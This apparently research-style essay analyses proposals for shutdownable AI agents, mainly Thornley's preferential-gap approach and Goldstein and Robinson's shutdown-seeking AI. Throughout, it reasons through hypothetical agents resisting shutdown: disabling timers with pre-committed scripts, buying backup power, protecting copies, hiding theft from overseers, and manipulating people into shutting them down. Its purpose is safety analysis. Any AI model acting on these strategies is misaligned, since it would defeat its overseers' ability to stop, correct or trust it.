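| What the agent believes | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown | What a POST-agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
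| Both outcomes are certain | Length 5, total 5 | Length 10, total 9 | Chooses at random |
| The timer is certain to work, but resistance may fail | Length 5, total 5 | 1% chance of length 5, total 4; 99% chance of length 10, total 9 | Chooses at random |
| Neither outcome is certain | 99% chance of length 5, total 5; 1% chance of length 10, total 10 | 1% chance of length 5, total 4; 99% chance of length 10, total 9 | Allows shutdown |

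In the last row, allowing shutdown is 1 unit better at both lengths, so Neutrality applies. In the top row, the options share no length, so the agent lacks a preference and sometimes resists. The middle row is less obvious because the options share one length and allowing shutdown is better at that length, which might suggest that the agent should prefer it.

Thornley and colleagues explain why it doesn't. In one example, an agent that cares about dollars has six options, and the outcome depends on which of three equally likely states of the world is actual.

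| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A is better than B in states 1 and 2, and neither is better in state 3, where their lengths differ. If an agent preferred A to B for that reason, the same reasoning would lead it to prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, so its preferences would form a cycle. Requiring a higher probability of doing better doesn't prevent this, because adding states and options produces a longer cycle. Thornley and colleagues conclude that a competent agent lacks a preference between any two lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

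A single cap that the agent considers certain is therefore enough to make its behaviour random. Real caps are rarely that certain. An administrator may extend a 24-hour limit, the timer may fail, or the machine may crash without sending a shutdown signal. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such an event is enough for the lengths to overlap, provided the same lengths also remain possible if the agent resists. They usually do, since someone may notice the disabled timer and shut the agent down at the original time. An agent that was certain of the cap would make the mistake Thornley describes, because it would still believe the cap had worked after running past it.

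Thornley's examples assume certainty for simplicity. This is harmless in Cross or Wait, because shutdown comes at the same timestep whatever the robot does. Certainty causes a problem only when it rules out a trajectory length under one option but not another.

The argument is convincing for an idealised agent, but it requires a sharp jump in behaviour. The agent should never resist if the timer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, but should sometimes resist if that chance is zero. A neural network may not distinguish between these cases. The gridworld training also teaches the agent to choose randomly when it can determine the trajectory length with certainty. An agent that treats a 99.9999% reliable cap as certain could apply that lesson and disable the timer in some runs.

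Thornley and colleagues reply that such behaviour would be self-defeating, much like paying to bias the ice cream wheel, so training should remove it. They call this argument "somewhat speculative" and plan to test neutral agents in gridworlds where a button delays shutdown only some of the time. A useful version of this test would gradually raise the button's reliability towards 100%, to see whether agents start to give up reward to press it before it is certain to work.

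A cap that is almost certain creates another difficulty, because running past it is evidence that something unusual has happened. Suppose the agent leaves the timer alone but is still running at step ten. The most likely explanation may be a fault in the machine, so the agent expects to have earned 7 units by then instead of 10. If it disables the timer and reaches step ten, it still expects 9. Allowing shutdown is now better at length 5 (5 units against 4) but worse at length 10 (7 units against 9). Neutrality therefore no longer determines the choice, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ resists shutdown if it gives length 10 a weight of more than a third.

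Thornley's paper does not cover this case, but it covers a similar one in which an agent takes successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Thornley gives several reasons not to worry much about that case. One is that if the agent allows shutdown and people leave it running, that is also good news for the agent, because it suggests that they will let it pursue its goals. Another is that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt to a serious one. In Thornley's example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a longer run only from 10% to 10.01%.

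The point about people's intentions is less reassuring for a hard cap, because a timer's failure to end the run gives the agent little evidence about what people want. Operators could reduce the problem by making sure that an agent can work normally past its cap, so that a failed timer doesn't give it reason to expect lower earnings.

### Agents that remember

A persistent agent keeps notes from one session to the next, but DReST depends on agents being unable to remember the lengths of earlier runs. Thornley explains that when an agent can always tell what situation it is in, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness. Agents learn to choose randomly only if they lack the information they would need to vary their choices deliberately.

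Under the formula, an agent that remembered its earlier runs could earn more than one that chose at random, although no published experiment has tested this. Suppose a series has 64 runs with two available lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can. Choosing at random earns about 67 units on average. An agent that kept count of its runs could earn about 102 by choosing the long run 32 times and then the short run 32 times. Its reward for long runs would shrink as it repeated them, but the multiplier for the unused short run would rise to 5.4 by the time it switched. This agent would delay shutdown in each of the first 32 runs.

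An agent could keep such a count with just a notes file like the billing agent's. Trainers could erase the notes between runs and let the agent keep them only after training. The agent might still choose randomly then, but it would be working in conditions that its training excluded. If developers later used the same reward to train the agent on its deployed sessions, including the notes, they would also be rewarding it for using its memory to plan its choices of length.

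Memory can also protect agents with preferential gaps from money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent has a long job worth $2. It has no preference between that and a short job, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short job and a long job worth $1, so it may swap again and end up with $1 instead of $2. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan at the start and stick to it, for example by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

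If a context reset erases the record of what the agent gave up, the agent can't follow a plan that depends on that record, which could expose it to the money pump. The danger is limited because, as Thornley shows, an agent satisfying Neutrality+ has complete preferences among same-length lotteries. The money pump works only when the agent considers some lengths impossible, as it might with a hard cap. Still, developers can't solve the problem of memory just by having agents forget everything.

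### Runs with no last step

The gridworld agents choose between runs of four moves and runs of eight. The same training would be very slow for agents that run for months. Suppose an agent chose between runs of one minute and runs of one month. Trainers could carry out all 64 runs in a series at the same time, since the agent can't see its earlier runs. But the gridworld agents trained on 2,048 series, and running that many one after another, at one month each, would take about 170 years.

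The trainers would also need to know *m*, the most the agent could achieve at each length. An agent that earns steadily makes 43,200 times as much in a 30-day month as in a minute. Thornley and colleagues tested what happens when nobody corrects for such differences. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time. The researchers suggest estimating *m* from samples of what agents achieve, or lowering λ to tolerate larger differences. Month-long runs would provide few samples, though.

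Developers would therefore probably train on short runs and hope that neutrality extends to long ones. The hopping robot shows that training on short runs can produce behaviour that lasts thousands of times longer. But hopping is much the same at every step, whereas an agent that is neutral between running for four minutes and running for eight might still strongly prefer a day to a decade, or the reverse.

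An alternative is to limit how long agents run. In 2022, David Dalrymple proposed a shutdown timer, under which the agent's goals cover only a limited period and it prefers to shut down afterwards. Thornley and colleagues think this would help, but doubt that any period is both long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe.

If there is no maximum length and every length is possible, the agent faces infinitely many lengths. Plain Neutrality can still settle a choice if one option is at least as good at every length and better at one. Neutrality+ is harder to apply because it adds up utilities across lengths, and Thornley's formal version covers only finitely many lengths. Thornley notes that the theory can accommodate infinitely many if developers carefully choose how much weight to give each length.

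Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step. If every trajectory length counts equally, the sum is infinite, even if the agent wastes a unit at the start. If length 1 has a weight of 1/2, length 2 a weight of 1/4, length 3 a weight of 1/8 and so on, the weighted total is 2 units without the waste and 1 with it, so the agent can compare the two options.

These weights would make a persistent agent extremely short-sighted, however. All lengths above 20 have a combined weight of slightly less than one in a million, so the agent wouldn't give up 1 unit now for a million units at step 21. Reducing the weight by only 0.1% with each extra step would solve that problem, since lengths above 20 would then have a combined weight of about 98%. But if the agent's total could double with every step, the sum would be infinite under either set of weights. Developers therefore need to estimate how fast the agent's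 achievements could grow, or limit how much it can value them.

Developers could instead use a finite list of lengths, with one for each step in the first ten years, one for any later shutdown and one for a shutdown signal that never arrives. The sums would then be finite as long as the utilities were. But all shutdowns after ten years would count as the same length, so the agent could prefer a later one, just as it could prefer a later shutdown on the same day when developers measured length in whole days.

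### What the agent learns to count

Even if the designer's definition is precise, the agent may learn a different one. In the gridworld, stepping on the button always makes the run longer, so "be random about how long the run lasts" and "be random about stepping on the button" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The second rule may be easier to learn, because the agent can see whether the button is still there but doesn't see a clock.

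Pardo and colleagues describe a similar effect in agents that can't see the time. Such agents often do well anyway, possibly because something they can see, such as the distance they have travelled, indicates how much time has passed. A language-model agent could similarly learn to treat the number of messages, the length of its context or the wording of a shutdown notice as the length of its run. These might all match the designer's definition in training, but in deployment a context reset would shorten the context without bringing shutdown any closer.

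Thornley and colleagues hope that neutrality will generalize well because it is a simple condition. But choosing randomly whether to press a button is also a simple rule, and the agent might learn that instead. Researchers could find out which rule an agent had learned by adding a second button that looks the same but doesn't extend the run. If stepping on it means missing a coin, an agent that is random about length should always avoid it, while one that is random about buttons should sometimes step on it. Researchers could also slow down some moves to find out whether the agent measures length in moves or seconds. Agents with neural networks, like those of Cullen and colleagues, suit these tests better than agents with tables, because a network can respond to a grid that wasn't in its training.

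## Whether the gaps give agents reason to resist or cause shutdown

An agent that has learned exactly the definition of length its developers intended may still meet situations that the definition handles badly. Whether it then interferes with shutdown depends on what it would gain at each trajectory-length. Let *g*(*l*) be the agent's gain from interfering at length *l*, minus whatever the interference uses up. In Allow or Resist, *g* is −1 paperclip at both lengths, so Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC) holds and a neutral agent allows shutdown. If *g* is above zero at even one length, a neutral agent is no longer guaranteed to allow shutdown.

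Developers can respond by adding a penalty of *c* units for interference at every length. A neutral agent won't interfere if *c* is larger than the highest value of *g*. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ won't interfere if *c* is larger than the average of *g*, weighted by whatever weights its training gave to the different lengths.

Thornley thinks ReSIC holds in almost all situations, but discusses several where it fails or where Neutrality itself would lead an agent to interfere. None of these cases depends on a faulty definition of shutdown.

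### A factory on top of the button

In the simplest exception, a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent put all its resources into making paperclips, so it couldn't have made more by leaving the button clear. Thornley replies that this resistance is accidental, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. People therefore only need several independent ways to shut the agent down.

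A very small advantage is enough to cause the accident. Suppose building on the button yields 100 paperclips at every trajectory length and the next-best site yields 99. Neutrality then requires the agent to build on the button every time. If the agent were charged 2 paperclips for building on the button, it would choose the other site. But once the factory is up, the agent won't move it if doing so uses up any resources, because a neutral agent doesn't use resources to make shutdown more likely.

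If a factory has a one-in-ten chance of blocking any given shutdown mechanism, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking three independent ones. But a button, a circuit breaker and a network cable in the same room are not independent, because one factory could cover all three.

### Survival as evidence of power

The second exception is the same as Allow or Resist, except that resisting yields 10 paperclips at the longer length instead of 2. The agent reasons that if it resists and is still running, it must be powerful, and a powerful agent could make 10 paperclips. So *g* is −1 at the shorter length and 7 at the longer one, and Neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Under Neutrality+, the agent resists if the longer length's weight is more than 1/8.

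Thornley replies that surviving after allowing shutdown is good news too. If so, an agent that allows shutdown would expect more than 3 paperclips at the longer length. With equal weights, it would have to expect more than 9 for its choice to change.

Thornley replies that the agent would prefer a feeble attempt at resisting shutdown. This assumes that surviving such an attempt is strong enough evidence of power for the agent to expect 11 paperclips at the longer length, even though the attempt raises the chance of reaching that length only from 10% to 10.01%. These numbers are hard to reconcile, although no published source seems to make this objection. In 10,000 runs, the agent would survive about 1,001 times if it made a feeble attempt and 1,000 times if it allowed shutdown. If trying never makes shutdown more likely, only one of those 1,001 survivals is due to resistance, so surviving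 is almost no evidence of power. The agent should then expect about 2 paperclips at the longer length, which makes a feeble attempt worse than allowing shutdown at both lengths. But a serious attempt still yields 10, and the agent no longer has a better, feebler option. Thornley's reply works if feeble attempts usually backfire, so that people shut down every agent that tries one except the powerful ones.

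Two further replies don't depend on those numbers. As an agent learns more about its own power and people's intentions, it learns less from surviving, but it still loses something by resisting. People can also increase that loss, for example by pledging not to support or trade with agents that resist. With equal weights, such a pledge would deter this agent only if it made the agent lose more than 3 paperclips at each trajectory length and the agent expected people to notice the resistance and keep their word.

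### Arranging resistance in advance

Thornley adapts a case of "managing the news" from Soares and colleagues. An agent makes $1 at each of its first two timesteps and sees the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent will make nothing at the third timestep and then shut down. If it lands heads, people will probably shut the agent down before the third timestep, but if they don't, it will make another $3.

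Before the coin toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. The first two rows of the table use Thornley's numbers, and the third is an added variation.

| | Chance of the shorter length (total $2) | Chance of the longer length after tails (total $2) | Chance of the longer length after heads (total $5) | Average at the longer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
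| Don't interfere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |
| Arrange to shut down after most tails | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $3.50 |

The robot doesn't change the total at the shorter length, and it raises the average at the longer length from $2.50 to $3.33. If building the robot is free, a neutral agent always builds it. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to arrange resistance here, whereas in the evidence-of-power case it only failed to rule resistance out.

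The agent wants the robot only before the toss, when the longer length includes poor runs after tails and rich runs after heads. The robot raises the average by adding more rich runs. Once the coin has landed heads, every longer run is equally rich, so adding more can't raise the average. If resisting then costs $1, the agent would be $1 worse off at both lengths, so it allows shutdown. Thornley's first reply is therefore that an agent can manage the news only if it can commit itself, or something it controls, in advance.

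The second reply is that such commitments use up resources. If the robot costs $1, building it leaves the agent with $1 instead of $2 at the shorter length and $2.33 instead of $2.50 at the longer one, so the agent doesn't build it. A smaller cost may not deter the agent. Neutrality doesn't require the robot if it costs anything, but rules it out only above about 83 cents. With equal weights, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ still builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. Robots are expensive, but a software agent could commit itself with a short script that waits for the news and then disables a timer. Developers would have to restrict or monitor such scripts, since writing one takes almost no resources.

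Thornley also argues that an agent that could easily commit itself would probably choose a fairly harmless policy of shutting down after all but the very best news. This is because shutting down after four in five tails removes most of the poor runs from the longer length and raises the average to $3.50 (third row of the table), more than the robot does. If the agent shuts down after 49 in 50 tails, the average is about $4.73, and adding the robot would raise it by only another 20 cents.

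This involves no resistance to shutdown, but the agent is now causing its own. The user loses nothing here, because the agent makes no money after tails. If tails meant making $1 instead of $3, the user would lose that dollar almost every time. If the definition of shutdown counts only signals from authorised people, the agent can't send one to itself. It would have to get a person to send one, perhaps by arranging to misbehave after tails.

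The reversal between the two stages also violates Independence, a standard rule of decision theory. Under this rule, an agent that prefers X to Y should still prefer X when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third option, Z. In Thornley's example, X has a 20% chance of leading to the longer length, and Y has an 80% chance. Both yield 1 unit at the shorter length, but at the longer one X yields 6 and Y yields 5, so a neutral agent prefers X. If each then has a 50% chance of being replaced by Z, a long run worth 1 unit, the average at the longer length is about 1.8 for X and 2.8 for Y, and the agent prefers Y.

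Agents that violate Independence can be vulnerable to money pumps, and Thornley accepts that this might lead a neutral agent to change its own preferences. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would then resist shutdown. Thornley replies that changing its preferences would probably be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that the agent would use the method that took the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

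### Stops that change the length and stops that don't

The gaps in the definitions can create a much stronger incentive than these exceptions. The paperclip agent builds on the button for one extra paperclip, not to keep running, while an agent that buys a backup power supply does so to keep working. If the stop it avoids doesn't change the trajectory's length, the agent has as much reason to avoid that stop as an ordinary agent has to avoid shutdown.

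Whether a stop changes the length therefore divides the earlier cases into two groups:

| What the agent could do | How developers measure length | Further cost needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the wire to the button | Until the agent receives the signal | None |
| Avoid a pause | In working steps | None |
| Resist a complete shutdown of its group | Until the group's last instance stops | None |
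| Avoid a pause | By the clock | More than 1 unit |
| Buy backup power before a power cut | Until the signal arrives | More than 2 units |
| Protect another instance from a partial shutdown | Separately for each instance | More than 2 units |
| Delay the signal from morning to evening | In whole days | More than 8 units |
| Set up the automatic process | To shutdown, with preferences over whole histories | More than 9 units |

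In the first three rows, interfering only makes a different trajectory length more likely, and it already makes the agent lose something at every length. In the other rows, interfering gives the agent more of what it values at a length it would have had anyway. Hard caps fit neither group when the agent is certain that they work. Its options then don't cover the same lengths, so it chooses between them at random, and adding a penalty makes no difference.

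The penalty needed to prevent resistance in the lower rows also grows with the time available. In the power-cut case, suppose shutdown is certain after *n* working steps instead of four. The agent makes 1 unit without the backup and *n* − 1 units with it, so the benefit is *n* − 2 units. A penalty of 3 units is enough if *n* is 4, but if *n* is 100, the benefit is 98 units and the same penalty is far too small. When a stop does change the trajectory length, a loss of 0.01 units is enough to prevent resistance, however long the agent would otherwise run.

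Thornley's replies are therefore much weaker in the lower rows. Better information doesn't weaken the motive, because the agent doesn't treat its survival as evidence of anything. The agent also has no reason to keep its resistance weak. Suppose avoiding a stop is worth 20 units. An attempt that uses 1 unit and works half the time nets 9 units on average, while one that uses 3 units and works 95% of the time nets 16, so the agent makes the more serious attempt.

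Pledges to penalise resistance can still help, but shutdown is not a penalty for a neutral agent. The penalty has to leave the agent worse off at a given trajectory length, for instance by taking away resources it needs for its work.

Such motives may not always lead to resistance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that an agent may have many goals, some of which conflict with keeping itself running. Respect for what people want is one example. POST allows an agent to act on such a goal when its options have the same length, so an agent that cared enough about its operators' wishes would leave the circuit breaker alone. The last column of the table shows how much it would have to care. But the proposal is meant to work even for an agent that cares only about paperclips, which has no such goal.

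In many of these cases people can also send the recognised signal. An agent that has bought a backup power supply won't give up anything to block the shutdown message, so people can use that message to stop it, remove the backup and retrain it. The gap is more dangerous when the message fails, since that is when people most need the breaker, or when the signal doesn't reach everything that is running, as with the automatic process or a protected second instance.

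### Work or Steal

A neutral agent can cause its own shutdown without wanting it, as the reckless agent does in Thornley's Work or Steal case when it steals $2 instead of earning $1 honestly. In the full version, the agent makes another $100 for its user if people don't shut it down at the next timestep. On average, the user ends up with $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals, so the agent gives up $97 of the user's expected money for an extra dollar.

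The agent steals for the money, not to get shut down. If stealing brought in only 99 cents, the agent would work instead, even though working makes shutdown much less likely. Thornley's condition that seeking shutdown is costly doesn't prevent the theft, because shutdown is a side effect of an action that earns the agent more at every trajectory length.

Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that people can at least shut this one down and retrain it. Some researchers worry that developers have to align a powerful agent on the first critical try, because a misaligned one won't let them try again. Thornley answers that only POST has to be right the first time, and that developers can correct the agent's other preferences later.

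Retraining doesn't undo the theft, and some first mistakes would be much worse than a stolen $2. Retraining also happens after shutdown, so an agent with preferences over whole histories may care about it. Suppose people restart the agent after every shutdown. An unchanged version would then make $200 for the user, and a version retrained to be honest would make $160. If hiding the theft would prevent the retraining, the agent would give up as much as $40 to hide it, at every trajectory-length. It would still shut down on request, but people might not know that it needed retraining. An agent with truncated preferences has no such motive, because it doesn't care about anything the next version does.

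### Whether the agent would still act openly

Thornley expects neutral agents to misbehave openly because they won't sacrifice anything for secrecy just to avoid shutdown. This depends on people responding to misbehaviour by shutting the agent down. They might instead pause it, cut its power or take away its access to a tool. If the response doesn't count as shutdown, the agent gets less done in a trajectory of the same length, so it has a reason to avoid being caught.

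The next table extends Work or Steal, and its last row is not a published result. Stealing secretly costs 50 cents, and for simplicity nobody discovers it. If the agent steals openly, people respond 99% of the time. In the last row, they respond with a pause that costs the agent $5 of work but doesn't change the trajectory's length.

| How people respond to open theft | Work | Steal openly | Steal secretly |
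|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, if the length turns out to be shorter | $1 | $2 | $1.50 |
| Shutdown, if the length turns out to be longer | $101 | $102 | $101.50 |
| A pause, at the longer length | $101 | $97.05 | $101.50 |

Open theft is the agent's best option at both lengths when people respond with shutdown. If they respond with a pause instead, open theft becomes its worst option, and the agent steals secretly. The pause deters theft if the agent can't hide it, since honest work is worth $101 to the agent and open theft only $97.05. The agent also works honestly if it expects people to catch more than one in ten hidden thefts and respond to those with the same pause.

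The same reasoning applies to obstacles in general. Suppose an agent wants to build a factory where somebody lives and sends a drone to drive them out. If it expects people to shoot down the drone but leave the agent running, it has a reason to hide the drone. That reason may not apply if people would shut down the agent instead, which is plausible after an attack on a person but less so after ordinary misconduct by a system that a business relies on. OpenAI responded to its agents' break-ins in 2026 with pauses, tighter restrictions and patches. An agent whose definition of length counts those responses as lost time would have had reason to avoid detection.

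Operators could restore the incentive to act openly by always sending the recognised shutdown signal first and investigating afterwards. False alarms would then interrupt a lot of useful work. The policy would work only if the agent didn't care what happened after the signal, including whether a restarted version had fewer tools.

An agent trained to get around obstacles might also learn to get around shutdown. Developers could train it on both ordinary obstacles and shutdown signals to teach it to treat them differently. The hardest cases would be borderline stops, such as a pause or a forced kill, because developers couldn't choose the right training examples until they had decided whether these counted as shutdown.

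### Agents that want to be shut down

Some gaps give an agent reason to cause a stop. An agent that counts only working steps may report a false fault so that it is paused until a faster machine arrives, and one that counts whole days may try to get the shutdown signal moved up to the morning. These motives arise only when an earlier or longer stop leaves the agent better off for the same trajectory length. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, which would make such motives permanent.

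To make such a system useful, developers would put obstacles between it and shutdown. In one example, they keep a shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer it access to the button in exchange for completing tasks. The AI does the tasks as long as it can't hack. Its goal also acts as a tripwire for this dangerous ability, because an AI that learns to hack opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill against people.

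A neutral agent exploits a definition of shutdown only when it gains from doing so at some trajectory-length. A shutdown-seeking agent always looks for the easiest way to meet the definition, so every gap is a possible route to its goal. Goldstein and Robinson give an example in which training teaches the AI to care about pressing the shutdown button instead of shutting down. The AI would then have a reason to disable the button before pressing it, so that it could keep running. They suggest building the goal more deeply into training, and mention work that links shutdown-seeking behaviour to rewards that are always negative.

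They also suggest defining shutdown by computing power, so that the AI's goal is to bring its usage below a threshold. This goal is easier to specify than human flourishing, but an agent like the billing agent could meet it by setting its loop to sleep for an hour. Its usage would fall almost to zero, then the agent would start running again. It might also be able to tamper with the usage meter.

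The definition of shutdown also affects one of Goldstein and Robinson's main arguments for safety. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to check that it has made them. They argue that shutdown is different, because an AI that has shut down can't do any more checking. An AI that is still thinking can also be certain that it hasn't shut down, provided that shutdown means it no longer exists. If shutdown means using little computing power, the argument fails, because an agent could still be thinking slowly below the threshold and doubting whether its power use had been measured correctly.

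An AI's incentives also depend on whether shutdown is permanent. An AI that wants a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off, especially if it has a second goal to return to. One that has learned to maximise the number of its shutdowns would need people to keep restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson think that an AI seeking permanent shutdown would have less reason to defend itself in this way.

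The best-known objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who argue that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might threaten them, or just do its job so badly that they gave up on it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can learn from this failure, because the AI ends up shut down and they can design a better environment for the next version. Developers could also respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power enough to stop it manipulating anyone, but not enough to count as shutdown. The AI might then find that doing its tasks gets it shut down sooner. This depends on developers knowing exactly what the AI counts as shutdown. If it counted the slow shutdown, they would be rewarding the behaviour they wanted to discourage.

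Thornley doubts that shutdown-seeking agents would be very useful. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a very capable one might shut down immediately, and that their approach could impose a "safety tax", meaning that people give up some of AI's benefits in return for safety. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* raises a similar objection to technical solutions to the shutdown problem in general. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, and then deploying systems with other goals. That would reduce the tax, but the deployed systems would lack the tripwire.

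Copies create the most extreme risk. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI might come to regard itself as identical with all its copies and similar versions, and might then try to destroy the world to ensure they were all permanently shut down. A neutral agent with the same view of its identity would have no reason to do this, because it has no preference for a shorter trajectory. It would still resist the shutdown of some of its copies if the last one would run for just as long either way.
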